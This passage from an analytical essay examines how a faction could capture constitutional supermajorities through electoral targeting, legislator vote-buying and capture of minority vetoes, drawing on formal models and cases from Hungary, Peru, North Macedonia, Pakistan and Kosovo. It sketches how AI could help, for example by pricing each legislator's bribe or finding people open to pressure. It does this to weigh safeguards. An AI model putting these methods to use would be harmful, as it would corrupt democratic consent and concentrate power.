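Tisza's larger margin in 2026 was still small in votes. It would have had to lose nine seats to fall below two thirds. A party that narrowly loses a district loses about three quarters of a seat overall, because its defeated candidate's votes then count towards the list. Tisza would therefore have had to lose roughly twelve districts. If the margins in its twelve closest wins were spread evenly between zero and ten points, which is a guess, about 17,000 voters in those districts, out of six million nationally, could have ended the supermajority by switching. An even swing across the country would have needed about 300,000 switchers to have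 the same effect. Late counting also showed how sensitive the seat count was to small changes in the vote. With 98 per cent of votes processed, Tisza had 138 seats. The remaining votes brought it three more, while its share of the list vote rose by about a tenth of a point.

### What AI adds to electoral organisation

Knowing where to campaign reduces the number of voters a party must win over from 300,000 to 17,000. Parties have long targeted marginal districts, but AI could estimate the result in every district each day, using polls, past results and canvassers' notes, and move volunteers and money accordingly. It could also schedule reminders for supporters who often fail to vote. Raising turnout requires reaching more people than conversion does, because a convert from the opposing party changes the margin by two votes and a supporter who would have stayed at home changes it by one. A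 party would therefore need 34,000 extra voters to match the effect of 17,000 converts.

The votes would be hard to win even with good targeting. Chen and colleagues found that support was still about 5 points different five weeks after a conversation with AI. At that rate, converting 17,000 voters would take about 340,000 conversations, enough to reach about half of everyone who voted in the twelve districts. The faction would also have to predict which twelve districts to target, and a two-point polling error would change the list. Opponents would be trying to win many of the same districts. AI helps most when the faction is already within a seat or two of the threshold, as Fidesz was in 2014 and 2018.

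AI may help less with recruiting candidates. Software can search a district for respected doctors or mayors and check their past statements for scandals, which would help a new party that needs a hundred candidates quickly. But somebody still has to persuade those people to stand. Tisza chose almost all its candidates in 2025 through a two-round primary, with a final vote open to any adult resident.

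Mapmakers have used computers for decades, and programs can already produce thousands of legal maps for a party to choose from. Better AI would mainly improve forecasts of how people will vote over the next ten years. Forecasts matter because an aggressive map gives a party many narrow wins, which a bad year can turn into narrow losses. Fidesz redrew some districts in December 2024, and analysts thought Tisza would need to win by three to five points to get a majority, but it won by almost 15.

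Splitting opponents could be the most valuable use of an AI advantage. In the invented country, a divided opposition gave party A 40 more districts, while compensation for winners gave it three more seats. A faction could work out which issue would break up an alliance and promote that issue to the voters who cared most about it. It could also help set up new parties. Hungary had 18 national lists in 2014, and some parties seemed to exist mainly to collect state campaign money. AI makes it much cheaper to produce a plausible website, a manifesto and a hundred local campaigns, though a party still needs real people as candidates and, in most countries, real signatures.

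The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 offer little direct evidence about any of this. In Hungary, the side better known for using AI lost. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by pro-democracy campaigners, judged that Orbán's "AI offensive failed to persuade" and that Magyar used little AI content himself. It credits Tisza's win to more than 2,500 local groups, Magyar's visits to over 700 towns and villages, and 79 per cent turnout. But the campaigners sympathise with that kind of organising, and they were judging AI videos and images, which are easy to see. A party would have no reason to publicise using AI to pick districts or schedule canvassers, so such use could have gone unnoticed.

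Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025 by the software engineer Takahiro Anno, used AI to answer voters' questions and collect suggestions for its manifesto. It won one upper-house seat that July and 11 lower-house seats in February 2026. AI helped the party organise, though novelty and a technically minded electorate probably helped too. At the same lower-house election, the Liberal Democratic Party won 316 of 465 seats, just over two thirds, with just under half the district vote and about 37 per cent of the list vote. Cheap organising tools may therefore help large parties by making it easier for small ones to compete against each other. Amending Japan's constitution also requires two thirds of the upper house and a referendum, so the Liberal Democratic Party still could not change it alone.

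### Proportional representation as a safeguard

Under proportional representation, parties receive seats roughly in line with their votes. Fidesz would have fallen short of two thirds of the seats at all four of its victories, since even in 2022 it won only about 57 per cent of the votes cast for parties that entered parliament. A faction with AI would gain roughly one percentage point of seats for each extra percentage point of the vote, and the 17,000 voters in marginal districts would no longer matter more than other voters.

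Verfassungsblog argues that a proportional system would also improve ordinary politics in Hungary, because even a simple majority would require parties to agree and voters could support the party they liked best. It says most cardinal laws would then become unnecessary. If Hungary keeps its current electoral system, the article suggests raising some thresholds to four fifths.

Proportional representation has serious drawbacks. Belgium went 541 days without a full government in 2010 and 2011 while its parties negotiated, and Israel held five elections between 2019 and 2022. A small party whose seats a coalition needs for a majority can demand far more than its share of the vote justifies. Long deadlock may also make people more willing to accept a leader who promises to end it, which would help a faction that wanted to concentrate power. Requiring parties to win 3 to 5 per cent of the vote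 before they receive seats reduces the number of parties, but gives those that qualify a modestly larger share of seats than of votes.

Proportional seats would also have protected Fidesz's constitution from Tisza. With the votes of 2026, a proportional system with the same 5 per cent threshold would have given Tisza about 109 seats, Fidesz 79 and the far-right Our Homeland 11. Tisza would have needed 24 more votes for any amendment, and only Fidesz would have had that many. A country that adopts proportional representation after a capture gives the old rulers a veto over the repairs, although supporters of reform can reply that Fidesz could not have written its constitution alone under such a system. The veto is a fair argument for Tisza to settle the constitution first, provided that it changes the electoral law afterwards.

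The details of a proportional system also affect how many seats a party's votes win. In 2023 El Salvador's assembly, which is elected proportionally, cut its seats from 84 to 60 and adopted the D'Hondt method, which favours large parties when each district has only a few seats. The next year Nuevas Ideas won about 70 per cent of the vote and 90 per cent of the seats. It would have passed two thirds of the seats under almost any rules, but the new ones left the opposition with very few.

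A party that wins two thirds of the seats can usually rewrite the electoral law too, so a proportional system needs its own protection. A proposal on Verfassungsblog would require voters to approve electoral laws in referendums, which Hungary's constitution currently forbids. Ireland has such a safeguard because its constitution prescribes proportional representation and can be amended only by referendum. Fianna Fáil, then the largest party by far, tried to replace the system with single-member districts in 1959 and again in 1968, but voters rejected the change both times.

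## What it costs to buy the missing legislators

When Fidesz was two votes short of amending Hungary's constitution in 2016, the far-right party Jobbik publicly offered to supply them if the government stopped selling residence permits to wealthy foreigners. Orbán refused, and the amendment failed. A faction can also look for individual legislators who will trade their votes for money, a job or the end of a prosecution. What it has to offer them depends on how many votes it needs, how much they dislike the amendment and whether anyone else is bidding for their votes.

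### A buyer and a defender

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) provides the standard model of vote buying. A buyer who wants the amendment makes an offer to each legislator. A defender sees these offers and replies with its own, up to a budget of W. Each legislator then votes with the higher bidder, and each side pays only for the votes it gets. In the simplest version, the legislators have no view on the amendment.

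Suppose the amendment needs 67 of 100 votes. If the buyer bribes exactly 67 members, the defender has to win back only one, so the buyer must offer each of them W, or 67W in total. If the buyer bribes 80, the defender has to win back 14. An offer of W/14 each is then enough, and the total falls to 5.7W. Bribing all 100 is cheapest, at 2.9W, because the defender must win back 34. With n members and a threshold of q votes, the blocking minority has n − q + 1 members, and the cheapest safe purchase costs

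nW/(n − q + 1)

The multiple of W is called the hurdle factor. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012) calculate it for several voting rules in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying*. It is 1.5 when passage takes two votes out of three and n when it takes unanimity, which matches the formula.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Blocking minority | Cost with no supporters at the start | Cost with 57 firm supporters |
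|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 2W | Nothing |
| 67 | 34 | 2.9W | 1.3W |
| 75 | 26 | 3.8W | 1.7W |
| 91 | 10 | 10W | 4.3W |

The last column assumes the defender cannot win over any of the 57, so the buyer spreads its money over the other 43. A faction with 66 firm supporters, one short of two thirds, only needs to match the defender's budget.

A higher threshold therefore requires a buyer to have a larger, but still finite, financial advantage. If the defender can raise $50 million, a buyer with no supporters needs about $147 million at a two-thirds threshold and $500 million at a 91-vote threshold, and a leading AI company could afford either.

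*Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier 1999) applies a vote-buying model to legislatures with several chambers. The buyer has to secure its majority in every chamber, while the defender needs to break only one, so the buyer's total cost is the sum of the costs for each chamber. If no member initially favored either side, the formula would give 3W for Hungary's single chamber and 5.9W for the two houses of the US Congress. Ratification, with each state counted as one voter, would bring the American total to 9.8W. Legislators may like high thresholds out of self-interest. In the model, a chamber that can choose its own hurdle factor does so to attract the largest offers to its members.

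### Legislators with opinions

Most legislators do care about constitutional amendments. Suppose each must be paid an extra c to vote for an amendment they dislike. Each additional bribe then costs at least c, so bribing everyone may be wasteful. With a threshold of 67 and c equal to a tenth of W, the cheapest plan is to bribe 92 members for 12.7W, of which 9.2W offsets their dislike. If c equals W, the cheapest plan is to bribe 74 members for about 83W.

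As dislike grows, the best coalition shrinks towards the bare minimum. Groseclose and Snyder thought bare-minimum coalitions should be rare. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that one of their conditions for such coalitions was wrong and derived the correct conditions. The correction does not affect the formula for indifferent legislators, but it matters for inferring from the size of a majority whether somebody bought it.

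The buyer's cost also depends on whether the defender makes the last offer. Le Breton and colleagues describe a different game, by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, in which both sides can keep raising their offers. Under simple majority rule with fixed budgets, each side's strength is its budget plus half the total value that legislators place on voting its way, and the stronger side wins. If legislators are indifferent, the richer side wins, however small its lead. That result covers only simple majorities, but extending the reasoning to 67 of 100 suggests that the buyer needs about twice the defender's budget, because it must pay for 67 votes while the defender, at the same price per vote, needs only 34. AI that let a faction answer every counter-offer immediately could therefore reduce the budget it needs from about 2.9 times the defender's to about twice.

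### Offers that cost almost nothing

A buyer with no rival may get the votes for almost nothing. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) imagines three neighbours voting on whether to sell their shared green to a developer on terms that would hurt all of them. Two votes are enough to approve the sale. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour is then a penny better off voting yes, whether or not the vote is decisive, so all three vote yes. With three yes votes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer owes no compensation and pays only three pennies.

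This works in a committee of any size and under any rule short of unanimity. Suppose an amendment would cost each of 100 legislators $1 million. At a threshold of 67, or even 99, the buyer pays each legislator a penny, for a total of $1. At a threshold of 100, every vote is decisive, so the buyer pays $100 million.

Dal Bó offers this as one explanation for how little interest groups seem to pay for political favours, and cites American data in which the benefits averaged about 10,000 times the spending. But buying votes for almost nothing depends on strong assumptions. The buyer must be able to observe every vote, and the legislators must believe its promises and be unable to make binding agreements with one another. A rival bidder can also defeat the scheme, although even a small entry cost may keep rivals out.

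The scheme also becomes expensive if voting yes hurts legislators whatever the result. If each member loses d in support at home, the buyer must pay d to one more member than the threshold requires. The total is 68d at two thirds and 76d at three quarters, so the higher threshold raises the price by only about an eighth. In this case, the price depends more on whether voters would punish a yes vote than on the threshold.

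*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* shows that a plain bribe can exploit the same weakness. In its example, three members each privately stand to lose between 0 and 1 if a proposal passes, and the proposal needs two votes. A buyer who bribes only two members must pay each of them 1 to be certain of winning, or 2 in total. Bribing all three takes slightly more than 8/27 each, or about 0.89 in total, because each member is then less likely to be decisive. In this model, a high threshold does raise the cost considerably when members' preferences differ widely.

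AI would help these schemes most by estimating what each legislator stands to lose, since a buyer who guesses too low can lose the vote. It could base the estimates on speeches, finances and local polls, then prepare a different offer for each member. Making the buyer's promises believable is harder, though holding the money in escrow and releasing it based on the official record of votes would reduce the need for trust.

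### A test with students

*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) tested the Groseclose–Snyder model in Zurich. In the sessions with seven legislators, 162 students played the buyer or the defender, and a computer cast the legislators' votes. Four votes were enough to win, so the title's "supermajorities" are the coalitions that buyers paid for, not a legal threshold. Winning was worth 300 points to the buyer. Its value to the defender varied, as did the legislators' dislike of the proposal. In some sessions the defender saw the buyer's offers before replying, and in others both sides bid at once.

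| Value to the defender | Legislators | Predicted spending by the buyer | Average offers by the buyer | Buyer wins when the defender replies | Buyer wins when both bid at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Almost indifferent | 25 | 69 | 80% | 93% |
| 12 | Opposed | 128 | 149 | 73% | 75% |
| 60 | Almost indifferent | 109 | 126 | 66% | 90% |
| 60 | Opposed | 238 | 141 | 49% | 78% |
| 180 | Opposed | 0 | 18 | 0% | 48% |

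The two spending columns cover the sessions in which the defender replied. For the third row, the formula gives 7 × 60/4, or 105 points, which rises to 109 because offers had to be whole numbers.

The students behaved roughly as the model predicts. When legislators were almost indifferent and the defender valued winning at 60, buyers bribed an average of 6.3 of the seven legislators, although four would have been a majority. They usually offered everyone the same amount, which left no cheaper vote for the defender to target. But in every row except the last, the model predicts that a buyer facing a defender who replies will always win, and these buyers often lost. Fehrler and Schneider attribute this largely to the buyers' mistakes. In the fourth row, about a third of them offered nothing, although winning would have been profitable.

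Good software would not make those mistakes, so a faction with AI might come closer to the model's prediction than the students did. The last two columns also suggest that a buyer gains from hiding its offers until it is too late for the defender to respond. When both sides bid at once, buyers won almost half the time even when the defender's stake was so high that the buyer should have given up. However, the students were playing for about 52 Swiss francs and did not risk prison or their seats, and the buyers knew the exact price of each computerised legislator.

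### Receipts in Peru

The best records of bribes come from Peru in the late 1990s, where Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's secret-police chief, kept signed receipts and filmed himself handing over money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid different people.

Fujimori's party won 52 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, nine short of a majority. Montesinos paid most of the opposition members he recruited between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. A member's official pay was about $4,500 a month, plus the same in expenses. One recruit received $50,000 after three weeks of bargaining. Recruits signed a receipt, an application to join Fujimori's party and a promise to take instructions from Montesinos. The bribes that gave the government its majority cost less than $300,000 a month in total. McMillan and Zoido put the judges'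 bribes at about $250,000 a month, which they call a guess because some records are missing.

Montesinos paid television channels more than $3 million a month. The most popular channel received $1.5 million of this. Another sold control of its news for $500,000 a month, under a contract that let Montesinos review each day's programmes before broadcast. McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the strongest check on the government, since Montesinos was willing to pay about ten times as much for it as for a majority in Congress.

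The prices may also reflect how many sellers he needed. If one legislator asked for too much, he could approach another, but a single independent channel could expose the whole scheme. To keep it secret, he needed something close to unanimity among the channels, which is expensive to buy in all these models. He did not bribe Channel N, a small cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides, and the government soon fell.

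Montesinos bought an ordinary majority, not the larger one needed for an amendment. But by 2000 his agency was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month, so he could have afforded many more legislators at the going rate, though it might have been harder to find enough who would sell.

### North Macedonia and Pakistan

Evidence from other cases is much weaker, because buyers rarely film their deals. In October 2018 Macedonia's government had 72 of the 120 votes in parliament and needed 80 to begin changing the country's name to North Macedonia, which would end a dispute with Greece and open the way to NATO membership. Eight opposition members, seven of them from the nationalist party VMRO-DPMNE, joined the government to reach exactly 80, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018).

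Cvetanoski (2018), in *(North) Macedonia, the price of a name*, reports that three of the eight were facing terrorism charges over the storming of parliament in 2017. They left house arrest just after Prime Minister Zoran Zaev gave a speech offering forgiveness for those events. Prosecutors were investigating a fourth, and a court had sentenced the son of a fifth to three years in prison. The Daily Herald reported that a VMRO-DPMNE official alleged three lawmakers had been offered between €250,000 and €2 million. The government denied bribery and any secret bargain.

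In December parliament passed an amnesty law. Transparency International's *Amnesty for Storming Parliament* records doubts at the time about whether the law was a bargaining chip for the amendment. The law did not cover everyone, and the Criminal Court refused amnesty to 13 defendants. The charges, releases and amnesty are facts, but it is only an inference, though a strong one, that a promise connected them to the votes. Some of the eight may also have thought the change was good for their country. One of them, Nola Ismajloska-Starova, who faced no charges, said her only motive was to make Macedonia more prosperous.

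Pakistan's constitution requires two thirds of each house for an amendment, or 224 of 336 members of the National Assembly and 64 of 96 senators. In October 2024 the 26th Amendment, which let a parliamentary committee choose the chief justice, passed with 225 and 65 votes. The government openly won the support of the religious party JUI-F by agreeing to changes in the text, including a deadline for ending interest in banking. It also relied on two senators whose party leader said they had voted under duress. Several other votes came from members who had won their seats with the backing of PTI, the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan. PTI accused the authorities of abducting and bribing legislators. The government denied this, and the accusations remain unproven.

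The 26th Amendment also made the 27th easier to pass. It created a constitutional bench in the Supreme Court, and in June 2025 that bench ruled that PTI was not entitled to a group of seats reserved for women and religious minorities. The seats went to other parties, which gave the governing coalition two thirds of the National Assembly. In November the Assembly approved the 27th Amendment by 234 votes to four. The amendment set up a separate constitutional court, placed the army chief, Asim Munir, over all the armed forces and gave him lifelong immunity from prosecution. In the Senate it received exactly the 64 votes it needed, two of them from opposition members. One of the two, Saifullah Abro of PTI, said he had voted for it out of support for Munir and announced his resignation.

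Vote-buying models treat each amendment as a separate purchase. Pakistan's case suggests that this can overstate the cost of passing several, because a faction that gets a few votes once may use them to change who holds the other seats. In all these cases, including Mexico's in 2024, when the coalition was one senator short, the faction needed only a handful of people. A decisive AI advantage could help it identify those with debts, ambitions or a relative in court.

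### Leverage that needs no bribe

A company made rich by AI could lawfully influence legislators by spending on their elections. By February 2026, AI companies and their investors had committed large sums to that year's American campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. These donors wanted different laws on AI, and none was campaigning for a constitutional amendment.

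Their disagreement is some protection, because it gives opponents of any one company their own funding. But the sums were unequal, and the same money has more influence in state legislatures, which also ratify federal amendments, because their campaigns cost much less than those for Congress.

Campaign money can work as a threat without being spent. In 2024 Fairshake, a group funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and Porter lost. Other factors may explain the defeat, but any legislator could see that opposing the industry might draw similar spending. If the threat makes 20 members change their votes, the group doesn't have to spend anything against them. This resembles Dal Bó's offer, in which the buyer pays almost nothing despite promising a great deal.

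Politicians have also long used promises of investment to win legislators' votes. President Lyndon Johnson won the support of Charles Halleck, a Republican congressman from Indiana, for the Civil Rights Act by offering a NASA research centre at Purdue University. A company could similarly offer a data centre, though data centres employ few people once they are running. When Meta announced a $10 billion site in Louisiana in 2024, it expected about 500 permanent jobs. Construction work and tax revenue may matter more to a poor district. A company whose AI could replace workers in many towns could make a stronger threat, because it could decide which towns kept their jobs.

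A government may also come to depend on one supplier's AI. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military got six months to phase them out, which suggests a quick exit would have been hard. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A supplier has little power over a legislature if a competitor can replace it, and far more if it alone can run the tax system or the army's logistics.

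Investment and supply contracts do not always corrupt consent. A legislator who accepts a research centre for the district may be representing the district's voters well. But the vote is no longer free if refusing would mean that the district loses jobs it already has, or that the state loses a service it can't replace.

### What the remedies cost

A secret ballot stops a buyer from checking that it got the votes it paid for. *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* (Vardy and Morgan, 2007) finds that secrecy works well when interest groups compete but much less well against a single buyer. A buyer that cannot see individual votes can still promise every member a payment if the amendment passes. With 57 loyal members and ten more to find, it may also be able to guess who changed sides. Secrecy also stops voters from punishing a legislator who sells out. Dal Bó therefore favours secret voting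 in general elections but thinks public votes may be better in legislatures, where fear of losing the next election can make a bribe much more expensive.

Disclosure helps the defender more directly. If opponents learn of an offer before the vote, they can respond to it, publicise it or call the police. Most disclosure laws cover only payments already made, often reported months later, so they would miss a threat that worked or a promised payment that never came due. A useful rule would also cover offers and meetings, and require publication several weeks before the vote. Such a rule would make honest negotiations slower and more awkward, and might expose donors to unpopular causes to harassment.

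To deter defections, Pakistan's constitution lets a party unseat a member who defies its instructions on an amendment, but by then the member's vote may already have decided the result. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes should not count. It reversed that ruling on 3 October 2024, less than three weeks before the 26th Amendment passed with defectors' help. Under the 2022 rule, buying a few individual members would have achieved nothing. But the rule would also have given party leaders control of their members' votes, so a faction could have negotiated with three or four leaders and ignored everyone else. In North Macedonia, the same rule would have let VMRO-DPMNE's leader block the name change, whatever the party's legislators thought.

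Enlarging a parliament is not a dependable defence against vote buying. Vardy and Morgan find that a larger body is harder for a lone buyer to capture but can be easier to capture when two buyers compete. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds that larger committees are cheaper to capture.

Public funding raises the defender's budget, and a high threshold multiplies the effect on the buyer's cost. In the basic model with no firm supporters, each extra dollar for the defender raises that cost by $2.90 at a two-thirds threshold or $3.80 at three quarters. The defender could not lawfully spend the money on bribes, but it could pay for lawyers, investigators, campaigns against defectors and its own AI. Taxpayers would bear the cost, some of the money would go to parties that exist mainly to collect it, and a governing majority could cut the funds just before proposing an amendment. A fixed sum for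 recognised opponents, payable as soon as anyone proposes an amendment, would make such a cut harder.

Peru's experience suggests spending part of such a fund on independent journalism. Montesinos paid far more to silence television than to control Congress, and the one small channel he ignored was enough to expose him. A faction that controlled most people's AI assistants and feeds could suppress such a story for less money, so the fund would also have to pay for ways of reaching the public that the faction did not own.

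## Whether minority groups' separate consent is harder to capture

A faction that needs to buy 67 out of 100 votes can start with the cheapest. A concurrent majority removes some of that choice by requiring approval from each of several groups as well as from the whole body. The faction then can't make up for a hostile group by winning more votes elsewhere, but it may be able to capture that group.

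### Calhoun and Lijphart

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice president, developed the idea in *A Disquisition on Government*, which he finished shortly before his death in 1850. The *Disquisition*, included in his *Union and Liberty* (1992), contrasts the numerical majority, which counts everyone together, with the concurrent majority, which takes the view of each major interest through its own majority. Calhoun thought that ordinary majority rule divides a country into people who pay more in taxes than they get back and people who live off the difference, and that written limits on power don't help the first group much because the majority also interprets those limits. His remedy was to give each interest a veto.

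The interest Calhoun had in mind was the slaveholding South. His political thought "consistently defended the minority slaveholding states", according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?*, and in 1837 he called slavery "a positive good" in the Senate. Enslaved people made up about 57 per cent of South Carolina's population in 1850 and had no say in whether the state consented. Calhoun's theory obscures this problem by assuming that government affects everyone within an interest in the same way, so each person can trust the interest's majority. The assumption also matters for capture, because a group's leaders may profit from a deal that harms its members.

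The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the modern case for group vetoes in the 1970s. Where people vote along ethnic or religious lines, a minority can lose every vote even when the count is fair. Lijphart recommended coalition governments that include all the main groups, self-government for each group, proportional shares of public posts, and a veto for each group over its vital interests. *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (McCulloch, 2017) quotes his reasons for expecting groups to use the veto rarely: other groups could retaliate, a group that has a veto feels safer, and everyone can see the danger of deadlock. These reasons apply much less to leaders whom a faction is paying than to leaders who answer to their group and expect to bargain with the others for years.

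### How the votes are counted

| Rule | Whole chamber | Separate consent | Who can block from inside a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, special-majority laws | Two thirds of votes | A majority of each language group | About 30 of some 60 French speakers |
| North Macedonia, amendments on minority rights | 80 of 120 members | A majority of members who say they belong to a minority | Half of those members |
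| Northern Ireland, after a petition | Over half, or 60% | Over half of both unionists and nationalists, or 40% of each if 60% of all members agree | Just over 60% of either bloc |
| Kosovo, amendments | 80 of 120 members | 14 of the 20 members in minority seats | 7 members |
| Cyprus in 1960, amendments | No separate requirement | 24 of 35 Greek Cypriots and 10 of 15 Turkish Cypriots | 12 Greek or 6 Turkish Cypriots |

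Belgium's special-majority laws, which cover matters such as the powers of its regions and language communities, need a majority within each language group. A constitutional amendment needs an election and then a two-thirds majority in both chambers, but no majority within each group. With roughly 90 Dutch speakers in the lower house, about ten French speakers could complete a two-thirds majority there, whereas a special law would need more than 30 of them.

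In North Macedonia, the double majority also covers ordinary laws on subjects such as language, education and local government. Haymond (2020) points out in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures* that the rule treats all minorities as one bloc. Ethnic Albanians have enough members to block a law, while the smaller minorities can't block one without Albanian votes.

Northern Ireland's rule applies to ordinary decisions of its Assembly, and the British parliament can change the whole system by statute. The rule is therefore better evidence of how groups use vetoes than of how well vetoes protect a constitution.

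### What happened when groups used their vetoes

In Northern Ireland, any 30 Assembly members could originally trigger the separate count by signing a "petition of concern". McCulloch counts seven petitions between 1998 and 2003 but 118 between 2011 and 2016. Of the 159 submitted by 2017, nine concerned the Irish language and four flags, but 19 concerned welfare reform and five same-sex marriage, according to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025). In November 2015 a majority of the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) blocked it with a petition, the New Statesman (2015) reported.

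The DUP could bring a petition of concern alone because it had more than 30 seats. Petitions became less common once the Assembly shrank from 108 seats to 90 and no party had 30, according to evidence in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021). A 2022 law now requires signatures from more than one party, a 14-day pause and then confirmation by 30 members. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that a petition led by the DUP still defeated a Sinn Féin bill on Irish-medium education on 24 November 2026.

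In Kosovo, the separate minority vote stopped a government that had plenty of support in the chamber as a whole. In February 2024 the government proposed constitutional amendments to allow integrity checks on judges and prosecutors. The amendments needed the votes of 14 members holding minority seats, but only eight of the 87 members present held such seats, according to Periskopi's *Parliament fails to pass constitutional amendments to self-using*. The veto works the same way whether the checks are a cure for corruption, as supporters saw them, or an attempt to control the courts, as a critic could see them. It does not stop every amendment, since in 2015 enough minority members agreed to a special court for crimes linked to the Kosovo war.

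North Macedonia's double majority can shift the contest to the majority group's votes or to who speaks for the minority. In the 2018 vote on the country's name, the government already had Albanian parties on its side and got the votes it lacked from the Macedonian opposition. After the 2006 election, the dispute was over who could speak for the Albanians. The winning party, VMRO-DPMNE, formed a government with the second-largest Albanian party instead of the largest, DUI. DUI boycotted parliament and returned in 2007 after the two sides agreed on a list of laws that needed the double majority.

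Cyprus had the strictest rules and the worst outcome. Its 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots, about 18 per cent of the population, 30 per cent of the seats. Laws on taxes, elections and town councils needed separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot members, and nobody could lawfully amend the most basic articles. In 1961 Turkish Cypriot members blocked tax laws, partly because the government was slow to give their community its promised share of civil service posts. They had no veto over those appointments, so they used their veto over taxes. McCulloch cites Cyprus as a warning that limiting vetoes to a narrow list of subjects can itself bring down a power-sharing system.

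In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments, which would have abolished the separate majorities. Turkey, a guarantor of the constitution, rejected them, and fighting broke out in December. Turkish Cypriot members stopped attending parliament, by choice according to Greek Cypriots and under threat according to Turkish Cypriot leaders. The remaining members passed laws without them, and in 1964 the Supreme Court accepted this on grounds of necessity. Turkish Cypriots had been able to use their veto to block taxes, but they couldn't use it to make the majority honor the agreement or count their votes once the two sides were fighting.

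### A smaller target

Suppose a faction already has 80 of a legislature's 120 votes, all from the majority community, which is enough for a two-thirds rule. A country that wants more protection could raise the threshold to three quarters, or require the consent of a majority of the legislature's 20 minority members. The faction would need 10 more votes under the first rule and 11 under the second.

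Buying the minority group's separate consent can cost much more than buying a supermajority, even when the two rules require almost the same number of extra votes. If the 40 members outside the faction would sell their votes at prices spread evenly up to 100 units, the cheapest ten cost about 138 units in total. If the 20 minority members' prices have the same spread, the cheapest 11 cost 330, because the faction needs more than half of the group and can't substitute cheaper votes from outside it.

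The price also depends on the size of the group and the share of it that must agree:

| Members in the group | Votes for a majority | Total price | Votes for two thirds | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 120 | 4 | 200 |
| 10 | 6 | 210 | 7 | 280 |
| 20 | 11 | 330 | 14 | 525 |
| 60 | 31 | 827 | 40 | 1,367 |

Requiring a very small group's separate consent may therefore add little protection. In Bosnia's upper house, each of the three main peoples has five delegates, so three people decide whether to declare a law harmful to their people's vital interests. A rich buyer could also afford a majority of a group of 20. At $20,000 a month each, the top of the usual range for bribes in Peru, 11 members would cost $220,000 a month.

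These prices assume that nobody bids against the buyer. If a defender with a budget of W can respond, the vote-buying formula puts the buyer's cost at about 2W for a majority of a 20-member group and 2.9W for two thirds. The costs are almost the same for a group of 60. The defender can also concentrate its money on a few members, so a small group is an easy target mainly when nobody is defending it.

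A two-thirds rule inside the group raises the price of consent from 330 units to 525, but it lowers the price of a veto from 275 units to 140, because seven members can block an amendment instead of ten. A faction that has already written its privileges into the constitution could keep them by controlling seven members. And if one disciplined party has most of the group's seats, the buyer may need to win over only its leader, however many votes the rule requires.

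Mass persuasion is less useful against a group veto. In a country with 10 million voters, a faction supported by half of them must convert about 1.7 million others, a third of its opponents, to reach two thirds. If a minority of 1.5 million must also consent and a tenth of it supports the faction, winning half the minority means converting 600,000 people, or 44 per cent of the opponents in that group. That is close to the 48 per cent that AI won over in the debating experiments, and people who think an amendment threatens their language or religion will probably be harder to persuade. AI may also add less to bribery here than in a large legislature, since human staff can already study a group of 20 members closely.

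### Who counts as the group

A constitution can name the groups that have a veto, or let members say which group they belong to. Naming them makes it harder for a faction to invent a group but leaves other people out. Bosnia's rules protect Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs but not Jews, Roma or people who reject ethnic labels. Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly choose a label, but those who choose neither "unionist" nor "nationalist" count only towards the overall total. Alex Schwartz of the University of Glasgow estimates that the cross-community rules reduce the centrist Alliance Party's voting power by about 41 percentage points compared with simple majority voting and increase only the DUP's, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (2026).

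Self-identification also lets outsiders help choose a minority's representatives. In the Hungarian town of Jászladány in 2002, non-Roma voters helped elect non-Roma candidates, including the mayor's wife, to the council meant to represent the Roma. Hungary later introduced a register of minority voters, which makes this harder but requires people to tell the state their ethnicity. In Kosovo's 2021 election, a new Bosniak list and a new Romani list won thousands of votes in areas where few Bosniaks or Roma live. Election authorities annulled those votes, and rivals suspected that Serb voters were trying to win extra minority seats for allies of the main Serb party. A faction with good data could do this more carefully, by moving just enough votes to win the seats that require the fewest.

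Voters outside a group can also choose its representative without pretending to belong to it. Croat parties in Bosnia complain that Bosniak voters have repeatedly elected Željko Komšić to the Croat seat in the presidency. Komšić is a Croat, and his supporters value his appeal across ethnic lines, but outside voters could use the same method to elect someone who had agreed to serve another group.

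Kosovo's Constitutional Court has tried to prevent this. In 2025 the majority in parliament elected Nenad Rašić, the one Serb member outside the dominant Serb List, as the Serb deputy speaker. The court later ruled the election unconstitutional because a majority of Serb members must propose the candidate, Alfapress reported. The ruling stops others from choosing the group's representative, but it also protects the Serb List's near-monopoly. The Serbian government backs that party, so a foreign state has influence over seats that can block any amendment.

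### Regions, generations and occupations

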